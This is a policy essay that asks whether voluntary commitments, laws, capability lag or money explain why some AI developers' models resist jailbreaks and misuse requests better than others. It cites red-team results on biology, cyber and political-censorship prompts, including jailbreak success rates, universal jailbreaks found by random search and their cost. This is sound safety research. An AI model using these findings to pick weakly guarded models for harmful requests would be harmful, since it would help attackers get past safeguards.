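The four American companies in FAR.AI's test made the same promise on the same day, so signing can't explain the differences between them. Signing also wasn't enough to produce strong safeguards, since Grok and Gemini were still easy to break two years later. Mistral's result is a less fair test of the promise because Cisco attacked Mistral Large 2, which came out only two months after the summit.

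China offers a better comparison, because Z.ai signed the voluntary commitments and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI didn't. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions and resisted hijacking for longer than the other two companies' models, as we would expect if the commitments worked. However, it refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks. With only three companies, the one signatory had a 1 in 3 chance of coming first by luck. GLM-5.2 was also probably the most capable of the three models, which might have helped it to recognise attacks.

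The result was the opposite for MiniMax, another Chinese signatory. In the MLCommons test, jailbreaks weakened its model more than they weakened the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which had not signed. Z.ai and the other signatories had promised public transparency about their approach to safety, but ten months later Z.ai had not published a framework, and when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, the company had released no safeguard results to compare.

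Chinese companies have made promises at home too. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China announced commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, that covered safety testing and other safety measures. DeepSeek's R1-0528, released the following May, complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. A general promise to test a model evidently leaves a developer free to release one that does badly in testing.

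### From a written threshold to a working filter

Some company frameworks are more specific than the Seoul text. They name a dangerous ability and commit the company to adding safeguards when a model might have it. If such a framework causes better protection, safeguards should appear when a model comes close to having that ability, and they should cover the same domain.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections for models that can help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability. It therefore applied the stricter protections, including Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" capability level for biology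 and chemistry. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level, as a precaution, and released it with several layers of defence. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of both companies' current safeguards to the year or more of work that followed these releases.

The other two companies, Google and xAI, also had written policies. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds in a broadly similar way, covering cyberattacks as well as biological and other weapons. According to METR, xAI had published only a draft by March 2025, months before Anthropic and OpenAI released their new defences.

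These policies seem most likely to have made a difference in biology. All four companies blocked at least 82% of FAR.AI's biology requests before the model answered, and random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of their models. Asked on the podcast why Gemini and Grok were so much stronger in biology, Gleave said that voluntary commitments had focused on biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature. Grok improved in biology but not elsewhere between versions 4.3 and 4.5, which fits this account.

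Gleave also gave a reason unrelated to voluntary commitments. Dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in cybersecurity. Because attack code looks a lot like ordinary code and programmers are among AI companies' best customers, a broad cyber filter would cost far more revenue than a broad biology filter. A company with no framework might therefore add biology safeguards first.

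The frameworks' wording only loosely matches what the filters block. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category, but it blocked 90% of the biology requests at the first stage and 1% of the chemical ones. Google's framework covers cyberattacks, but Google blocked no cyber requests. Each company writes its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A company whose framework commits it to act at that point can still fail to recognise that a model has reached it.

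### Cautious companies promise more

Companies that worry about misuse may make more voluntary commitments and also build stronger safeguards, so signatories could have safer models even if the commitments had no effect. In an invented example, five of ten developers are cautious, and their models comply with 10% of harmful requests. The other five are careless, and their models comply with 50%. Four of the cautious developers and one of the careless ones sign a pledge that changes nobody's behaviour. The average compliance rate is then 18% among the signatories and 42% among the rest, a gap of 24 percentage points.

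The dates of the real policies fit this explanation. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, months before the Seoul summit. Google published its framework four days before the summit, and xAI came last. The two companies that committed earliest now have the strongest safeguards. With four companies, that would happen by chance 1 time in 6. Even if it isn't chance, early commitment could be a sign of caution, or it could have given the two companies more time to improve.

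Outside testing may also have contributed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes how his team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, and helped the companies fix them. This cooperation would strengthen a model whether or not the company had a framework. But the companies chose to cooperate, and cautious companies are probably more willing to let outsiders attack their models.

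Self-selection doesn't easily explain a few cases. Amazon published its framework after the Seoul summit, yet its Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate of the 15 models in Cisco's conversation tests, at about 8%. Meta and Cohere had both published frameworks by March 2025, but Enkrypt AI's attacks that year still succeeded on both companies' models well over half the time. So a published framework isn't a reliable sign of caution either, at least for resistance to jailbreaks. However, Meta's and Cohere's models are open-weight and had no provider's filter.

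Gleave concluded from the leaderboard that relying on voluntary commitments is "nonsense". FAR.AI's results show that a shared promise failed to bring four rich companies up to one standard, but not that it had no effect, because nobody knows how Gemini or Grok would have handled biology requests if their developers had promised nothing.

The timing in 2025 is the best evidence that frameworks had some effect of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced major new defences with the models that they thought might have crossed a threshold in their written policies. A generally cautious company could have added its classifiers at any time and in any domain. But Anthropic had published its research on the classifiers in February 2025, three months before it needed them for Opus 4. It may have built them because its policy would soon require them, or it may have wanted them anyway and used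 the policy to decide the release date. Internal budgets and planning documents from before February could help settle this, but the companies haven't published them.

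## Legal rules, the models they bound and the behaviour they targeted

Laws can bind companies that make no voluntary commitments, so legal differences might explain gaps in safeguards that commitments don't. To check this, we need to know which rules applied to each model when testers examined it. The developer's home country is a poor guide, because whether the main AI laws in Europe, California and China apply depends on where a company offers a model, how much computing power went into it or how much the company earns.

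The EU's AI Act covers every provider that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) on the European market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). If OpenAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral offer similar models in Paris, they have the same duties. A gap in safeguards between a French model and an American one therefore doesn't measure the effect of European law, because that law covers both.

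### What each law requires

The table gives training compute in operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs during training.

| Rule | Who it binds | From when | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data |
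| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations | The same dates | Adversarial testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | A report with each new model and reports of critical incidents; larger companies must also publish and follow a safety framework |
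| China's Interim Measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 | Control of prohibited content; a security assessment and filing before launch for services that can influence public opinion |
| China's test standard, TC260-003 | Companies preparing for that assessment | February 2024 | Minimum scores on tests of what the model generates and refuses |

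The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic European duties, which mostly concern documentation. A provider must record how it tested its model, but none of these duties requires the model to refuse a request. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply most of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. A company that publishes its weights can therefore have fewer legal duties than one that doesn't, which makes it harder to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of publishing the weights.

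The systemic-risk duties are closer to safeguards. Providers must attack their own models to look for serious risks and reduce them, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses none, and the Commission can designate other models, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

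Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues", which it had been holding with providers for a year before those powers took effect. European law may therefore have influenced some companies before August 2026 in ways that outsiders couldn't see.

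SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, which had been a voluntary commitment. Each company still chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a maximum rate at which models may comply with harmful requests.

China's test standard sets numerical targets. A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. The standard lists 31 risks, first violations of "core socialist values", then discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. None is specifically about hacking or weapons of mass destruction.

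### Which tested models the rules covered

Most of the models in the earlier comparisons either came out before the Western rules applied or may have been too small for the strictest ones. This table lists models as "covered" on the assumption that the developer offered them in the place concerned.

| Tested model | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM (2023 version) | Predates them | Predates it | Predates them |
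| Mistral Small and Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Predate them | Predate it | Not bound |
| DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 | Predate them | Predate it | In force |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Below the threshold | Predates it | In force |
| gpt-oss | Probably below the threshold | Predates it | Not bound |
| GPT-5 | Probably covered | Predates it | Not bound |
| GLM-5.2 | Depends on training compute | Z.ai's revenue is too low for the framework duty | In force |
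| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | Probably covered, but tested before enforcement | Probably covered | Not bound |

The entry for DeepSeek V3.1 comes from a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at each step × tokens of training text.

DeepSeek has said that V3, the model from which it developed V3.1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek trained V3.1 further, but it would have had to triple the total to reach the threshold. A model below the threshold isn't presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it as posing one.

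Z.ai's position under SB 53 depends on its revenue, which in 2025 was far below the $500 million threshold. A Californian company with the same revenue would also fall below it. Calling Z.ai "Chinese" and its American rivals "regulated" would hide the fact that the difference is due to revenue.

These dates limit what Western law can explain about CAISI's 2025 results. R1-0528 and Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, before either the European duties or SB 53 applied. GPT-5 and gpt-oss came out only days after the European duties began, too soon for those duties to have influenced their training much. Companies may have prepared early, since the AI Act had become law in 2024, but the strong results for American models weren't a response to duties already in force.

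FAR.AI's July 2026 test is more useful because the developers of its four American models probably had the same duties under both laws, yet the models differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Either the laws allowed widely different standards, or some companies weren't yet complying. We can't tell from this comparison whether all four models would have done worse without the laws. The Commission also couldn't yet fine anyone.

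### Mistral and the idea of a Western group

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mistral-Small-Latest was the least secure, and its results were very different from Claude's, although both are Western models.

The researchers wrote 200 requests, 50 for each kind of weapon, and took another 180 from FORTRESS, a public set of harmful requests. They sent each request to every model in three ways: plainly, in disguised text and inside a published jailbreak, for a total of 1,140 prompts per model. Two raters judged whether each response was safe, and a third step settled their disagreements.

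On the team's own 200 requests, attack success rates ranged from 89% to 96% for Mistral's model and from 2% to 28% for Claude Opus 4, depending on the form of the request. The abstract exaggerates the gap by comparing Mistral's highest rate with Claude's lowest. The 87-point gap that Kumar and colleagues report elsewhere seems to be for plain requests, 89% against 2%.

Mistral's model stood out mainly because it answered so many plain requests. The median for all ten models was 33.8% on plain requests and 86.0% under the jailbreak, so Mistral's model was about 55 points worse than the median without a jailbreak and at most 10 points worse with one. Under the jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 27% to 84%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 17% to 86%. Even without Mistral, it would have been wrong to group the American models together as strongly safeguarded in this test.

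The exact figures are open to some doubt. All five researchers work for the security vendor Enkrypt AI. They counted a response as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful material from the prompt, which gives an attacker nothing new. They also compared one of Mistral's smaller models with Anthropic's flagship. Size can't fully explain the gap, though, because OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4.1-nano also did better than Mistral's model.

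The AI Act's strictest duties did not apply to Mistral-Small-Latest when Kumar and colleagues tested it. They ran their tests in the second quarter of 2025, before the duties began that August. The model was also almost certainly too small. Mistral's small models of that period had about 24 billion parameters, and by the rule of thumb above, one of them would have needed

10²⁵ / (6 × 24 × 10⁹) ≈ 69 trillion tokens

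to reach the threshold, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, as the European Commission confirms. The 89% to 96% range is therefore no evidence that the Act fails. Claude Opus 4 did well without being subject to it either.

The name "Mistral-Small-Latest" refers to whichever version is current, so a customer who uses it now may get a much safer model. The Mistral model that did badly in Cisco's test, Mistral Large 2, dates from 2024. A newer one, Mistral Large 4, appears in an October 2026 test by the evaluation company Vals AI, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). That test measured only political content, so the results don't show how the model handles requests about weapons.

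The evidence does not support grouping European models with American ones as strongly safeguarded. Mistral's older models did badly in two separate tests, which covered no other European developer. A newer Mistral model might do far better, as Grok did in F5 Labs' later rankings, and another European developer's models might have done better than Mistral's.

### Political content as a check

Chinese law is a better test of whether rules affect behaviour, because it makes specific demands about political content, which outsiders can measure. The political scientists Pan and Xu describe these demands in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Providers must screen out illegal content and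 retrain models that produce it.

China's internet regulator enforces these rules by auditing how models answer politically sensitive questions, and Article 21 applies penalties from several existing laws to violations. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration required before launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

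If rules shape the behaviour they target, Chinese models should differ from American ones on Chinese politics, and they do. NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. Ticong writes that in one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

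Pan and Xu found a wider gap by measuring refusals. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China, which all came from OpenAI or were based on Meta's Llama 2, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. If we count companies rather than models, four Chinese developers' models refused more often than those of two American ones, which would happen by chance 1 time in 15.

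Models that Chinese law does not bind can also refuse political content. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1, like DeepSeek R1, refused politically sensitive content that had little or no malicious intent. Any one refusal may come from general caution about politics, so the case for an effect of Chinese law depends on differences in how developers' models answer the same questions about China.

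### Training data as a rival explanation

A model could learn official Chinese positions without anyone training it to obey a regulator, if those positions are common in its training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, provide strong evidence that this happens. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents shared long passages with such articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

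The researchers then ran an experiment on Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on government-scripted news, on other Chinese news about similar subjects from the same dates, and on general Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese, and the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

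No Chinese rule on AI was involved in that experiment, so some of the political slant in DeepSeek's models probably comes from their training text. That part of the slant may still result from Chinese regulation, but of the press rather than of AI companies. Both kinds of regulation might count as reasons why Chinese models lean towards Beijing, but someone deciding whether to copy China's AI rules would want to separate their effects.

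Training text is a less convincing explanation for refusals. A model trained on a great deal of official news would probably repeat the official view rather than decline to answer. If critical information were missing from its training, it might make something up. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. That error could come from gaps in the training text or from deliberate avoidance, but a stock apology looks more like something the developer trained the model to give or added with a filter.

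Successive DeepSeek models provide a more direct test. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the two share most of their training text. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions asked in Chinese, while the original R1 did so for 30%. Later training is therefore the likelier reason for the 22-point fall. Teaching R1 to reason may have changed its answers as a side effect, but the China Media Project also found that the next version, R1-0528, gave more stock responses resembling official statements, which is harder to explain that way.

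The political refusals are also in the weights. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that they persist when people run R1 privately, and lists about 10,000 English prompts that reliably trigger them. The Interim Measures regulate services for the public in China, so DeepSeek could have filtered its Chinese service and published weights without these refusals. Training one model for everyone may have been cheaper, in which case a domestic rule changed how the model behaved for users in other countries.

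### Differences between languages

If training text were the main cause, the political slant should be strongest in Chinese, the language of most Chinese state media. Some results fit this prediction. CAISI found that answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Ozerov found that answers from most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when the questions were in simplified Chinese.

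But a rule could produce the same pattern, because a company that mainly wants to satisfy a regulator in Beijing has most reason to train its model on questions in Chinese. The comparison between countries is more informative. In Ozerov's results, the difference between languages was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones, so the language of the question doesn't fully explain it. But Chinese developers may also train on more Chinese text, which could widen the difference even if AI rules had no direct effect.

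Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that all the models they could compare refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that the difference within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave nearly the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Chatbots on a company's own service can have filters that work in every language, which might explain why these results differ from CAISI's for Kimi.

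The form of political control in Chinese models is also changing. Ozerov reports that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and more often endorse the official position, although DeepSeek's latest still refuses a lot. One possible reason is that China's test standard limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. A tester who counted only refusals might wrongly conclude that political control had weakened.

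Ozerov's results also limit how much we can attribute to the law. Chinese models sometimes criticised the Chinese government, and one Z.ai model answered plainly that China violates human rights. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the US generally reduced its pro-China slant. Even if the rules push all Chinese developers in the same direction, models still differ between companies, and the same model behaves differently depending on how it is used.

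### Markets, money and the date of the rules

Chinese models might also refuse political questions because their developers have less money, weaker technology or different customers. Pan and Xu checked this with 30 less sensitive questions about China. If Chinese models were just worse at answering, they should have done badly on these too. But they refused these questions much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank.

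This is good evidence against a general lack of ability or money. It is weaker evidence against the training-data explanation, because Pan and Xu chose topics they judged less sensitive and confirmed that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Chinese training text would also cover those topics better than more sensitive ones. Missing data and direct censorship therefore both predict a smaller gap on these questions.

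ChatGLM, from the developer now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused 10% of the time, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. Pan and Xu don't treat this as proof of cause, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. ChatGLM also came from a regulated environment, because China had censorship rules before the Interim Measures. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and to content rules from 2020.

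Together, the results make it likely that Chinese content rules directly influenced the models' behaviour. Training data probably accounts for part of the pro-government slant, but it doesn't easily explain stock refusals or the change between V3 and R1. I'm less confident about the size of the effect. None of these studies observed a Chinese developer free of the rules, and Pan and Xu say that their design can't establish cause.

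### What this implies about dangerous requests

DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by December 2025, so DeepSeek clearly could train a model to refuse. Yet R1-0528 answered nearly all malicious requests under a common jailbreak. This makes it hard to attribute its weak safeguards entirely to a lack of money or skill. DeepSeek seems to have put considerable effort into the behaviour that Chinese regulators check.

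But the contrast is partly due to how the models were tested. Testers mostly asked the political questions without a jailbreak, but used one with the malicious requests. DeepSeek's political refusals might fail under jailbreaks too, and testers could check this by using the same jailbreaks on political and dangerous questions.

Some evidence suggests that political training is harder to undo than training to refuse dangerous requests. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* describes a China Media Project study in which developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove official framing, while jailbreaks got several of the models to give information about explosives and poisons. But removing a slant through further training is a different task from getting past a refusal with a prompt, so the study doesn't show which kind of training was stronger. The slant also isn't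 always permanent. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that a model the company CTGT distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which DeepSeek's own model denied. CTGT sells customised models, so it has an interest in showing that such problems can be fixed.

Chinese regulation of dangerous capabilities has been much less specific. The Interim Measures ban content that endangers national security, which could cover some attacks. But in July 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts still regarded rules on the cyber and biological risks of open-weight models as a future possibility. That September, Homeland Security News Wire reported that China's standards body had only begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse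 open models.

China therefore shouldn't count as simply "regulated" or "unregulated" in a comparison of safeguards. Its developers faced detailed, enforced rules on politics and much vaguer ones on hacking and biological weapons, and their models had tighter controls on politics than on the other two. We would expect this pattern if companies respond to the rules that regulators check, but it doesn't prove that an equally detailed rule on weapons would work. A regulator can easily ask a model about Tiananmen Square and read the answer, but judging whether a biology answer would help someone make a weapon takes scarce expertise. A model that passes the regulator's plain questions may also still fail under a jailbreak.

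## Comparisons at equal capability, and the part played by money

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies call for stronger safeguards only once a model becomes dangerous enough. A developer several months behind its American rivals may not yet have reached the capability level at which they added these safeguards. To allow for this, testers can compare its model with a rival model of similar capability, even if the rival model came out earlier, rather than with models on sale at the same time.

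Suppose every developer adds a filter as soon as its models reach a certain level of hacking ability, and the filter lowers compliance from 40% to 5%. American developers reach that level in January and Chinese developers in September. A test in June would find 5% compliance for American models and 40% for Chinese ones, even though all the developers follow the same policy. A test that matched models by capability would compare the Chinese models of June with the American models of the previous October and find 40% for both.

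Matching models on capability doesn't suit every question. A criminal can choose any model on the market, so the gap in safeguards between models available in the same month is a better guide to current risk. And if US export controls on chips slow Chinese developers down, a developer's country affects its safeguards partly through capability, and matching removes that part of the effect.

A matched comparison also gives the later model an advantage, because its developer has had more time to learn from published research and from rivals. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes safeguards as improving over two years of testing, although protection still varied between companies. If a newer Chinese model has weaker safeguards than an equally capable older American one, the lag in capability can't explain the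 difference.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI estimates capability with item response theory, a method from school testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*difficulty* − *ability*) / 400)).

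In its May 2026 report, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because it includes private tests that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. But which estimate we use affects what safeguards we should expect from DeepSeek. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says GPT-5.4 is the company's first general-purpose model with protections for high hacking ability. GPT-5 did not have these protections. A company that says its model matches frontier models can't easily argue that the model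 is too weak to need their safeguards.

How closely open-weight models match closed ones depends on the kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag on hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models AISI tested through most of 2025.

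| Measure | Nearest American match for GLM-5.2 | Nearest American match for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All domains (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, 6 months older | GPT-5, 8 months older |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

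The last entry suggests that AISI's range understates how far DeepSeek is behind. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best hacking models when it came out, so a model that does worse than it seven months later is more than seven months behind on that task. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

A single ability score also hides differences in what models are good at. Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for hacking overall, but GLM-5.2 solved none of its multi-stage attack scenarios, on which the other three did better. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. These models are therefore only roughly equal in capability, and where they differ, GLM-5.2 is usually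 weaker.

### Hacking safeguards at the same level of ability

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking. What safeguards did those two models have when they came out?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with no special cyber protections beyond refusal training. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the model to help with cybersecurity education and to refuse practical help with malware or stolen credentials. OpenAI saw no plausible chance that GPT-5.2 had reached its "High" level for cyber, which calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports that even the coding edition, which was much better at hacking, stayed below that level.

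GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-development tasks, which is roughly what one would expect from a model trained similarly to GPT-5.2. CAISI left GPT-5.2 out of its safeguard tests, so this compares GLM-5.2's measured behaviour with OpenAI's description of GPT-5.2.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with somewhat more protection. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking, but the model had reached the top of the company's cyber tests, scoring about 100% on one public benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model announces new probes that detect signs of misuse, and says the company "may choose to implement" real-time blocking. Anthropic's launch post said there were six probes and also described blocking as a future possibility. At release, the new cyber safeguards mostly helped Anthropic notice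 misuse and respond to it, for example by acting against an account.

Anthropic also reported that refusals did not reduce Opus 4.6's performance in the company's own hacking tests. This suggests that the model rarely refused technical tasks either, though Anthropic ran some of the tests on versions without safety training. CAISI tested Opus 4.6's safeguards in July, with the filters that customers had by then, so those results can't show how the model would have responded in February.

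Two other matches give opposite results. GPT-5.3-Codex, which AISI found comparable to GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks, had dedicated cyber safeguards, and OpenAI built GPT-5.4's safeguards on them. But Google blocked none of FAR.AI's cyber requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro before the model answered, even in July 2026. Some American companies had therefore begun to add cyber filters to models about as capable as GLM-5.2, while others had not.

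Much of the same-month gap on technical hacking tasks could therefore come from the lag in capability. In CAISI's tests of exploit development, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, so OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to install filters. When models are matched on capability, the main remaining difference is monitoring. Anthropic could monitor Opus 4.6 for misuse on its own service, but nobody can monitor a copy of GLM-5.2 on a private machine. That difference comes from publishing the weights and would be the same for an American open-weight model.

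### Why the biology gap remains

Lag explains much less in biology, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had strong biology safeguards by the time their models reached GLM-5.2's general capability level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as "High" for biological and chemical risks and applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, the stricter protections it had first used for Opus 4.

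CAISI's measurements are consistent with this. Opus 4.6 was among the American models that answered far fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2, though filters may account for part of the difference. DeepSeek V4 answered more than GLM-5.2, although GPT-5, its nearest match in capability, had included biology safeguards since its release in August 2025. OpenAI had switched them on as a precaution, without definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. DeepSeek could have taken the same precaution, at least on its own service.

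The capability gap was also much smaller in science than in hacking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a harder science test, the scores were 74.5% and 79.5%, with a standard error of about 3 points each. Models are now close to the ceiling on GPQA, so it can't distinguish between the best ones, and neither test measures the ability to help with a weapon. But these scores don't suggest that GLM-5.2 knew too little biology to need safeguards.

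### Revenue and the cost of safeguards

Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $350 billion for 2024, more than 3,000 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in billions of dollars a year, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. If safeguards depended on revenue alone, Z.ai's would be far weaker than those of the other four companies.

Exact ratios for the younger companies are hard to interpret, because the press often reports their revenue as an annualised rate, one recent month multiplied by twelve. This makes a growing company look bigger. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. If it grew steadily through 2025, the annualised rate at the end of the year was

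2 × ln 2 × $105 million ≈ $146 million,

or 39% more than the company earned over the year.

Revenue also understates what Z.ai could spend, because investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it went public that January. It could raise $65 million, more than half a year's revenue, by selling new shares worth 0.1% of that value. Z.ai would still have to choose between safeguards and computing power for its next model, but it could have paid for a safety team.

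Filters are not prohibitively expensive to run either. In its 2025 research on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic reported that the filters added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In AISI's price comparison, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Adding 23.7% would raise the GLM-5.2 price to about $57, a third less than the price with Opus 4.6.

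DeepSeek might find a filter harder to afford. The same attempt cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, and a filter large enough to be useful could add far more than 23.7% to such a low price. These are list prices, though, so they don't measure what it costs a company to run its model. A filter also protects only the developer's own service, so a company that expects most users to run the weights elsewhere gets less protection for its money.

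Finding weaknesses is cheap. FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 found 63 at about $58 each, or roughly $3,700 in total. Z.ai earned that much every 20 minutes in 2025. Fixing them takes skilled people, and outsiders rarely see how many a company employs for this. The Opus 4.6 system card gives a rough idea of Anthropic's effort. Three teams tested the model for dangerous abilities, and a fourth reviewed their findings. Even so, the company says it worked under time pressure and relied on Opus 4.6 itself to debug some of the tests. More money doesn't necessarily give a company more time before a launch.

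### Whether money is necessary or sufficient

Money is not sufficient for strong safeguards. Google is the richest of the four companies in FAR.AI's test, yet the test found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Claude or GPT. Meta is also rich, but its Llama 3.1 failed almost as often as DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Safeguards at a rich company can also weaken from one version to the next. In OpenAI's own tests, the faster edition of GPT-5.2 resisted known jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, which OpenAI attributed partly to grading errors and partly to a real decline on some requests for illicit help.

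A large budget also does not protect all of a company's products equally. F5 (2026) found that three of the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scored between 88 and 92 on its security index, above most closed models, while a small model in the family had no safety behaviour of its own. Alibaba may have spent less on the small model, or small models may be harder to protect, as the MLCommons results suggest.

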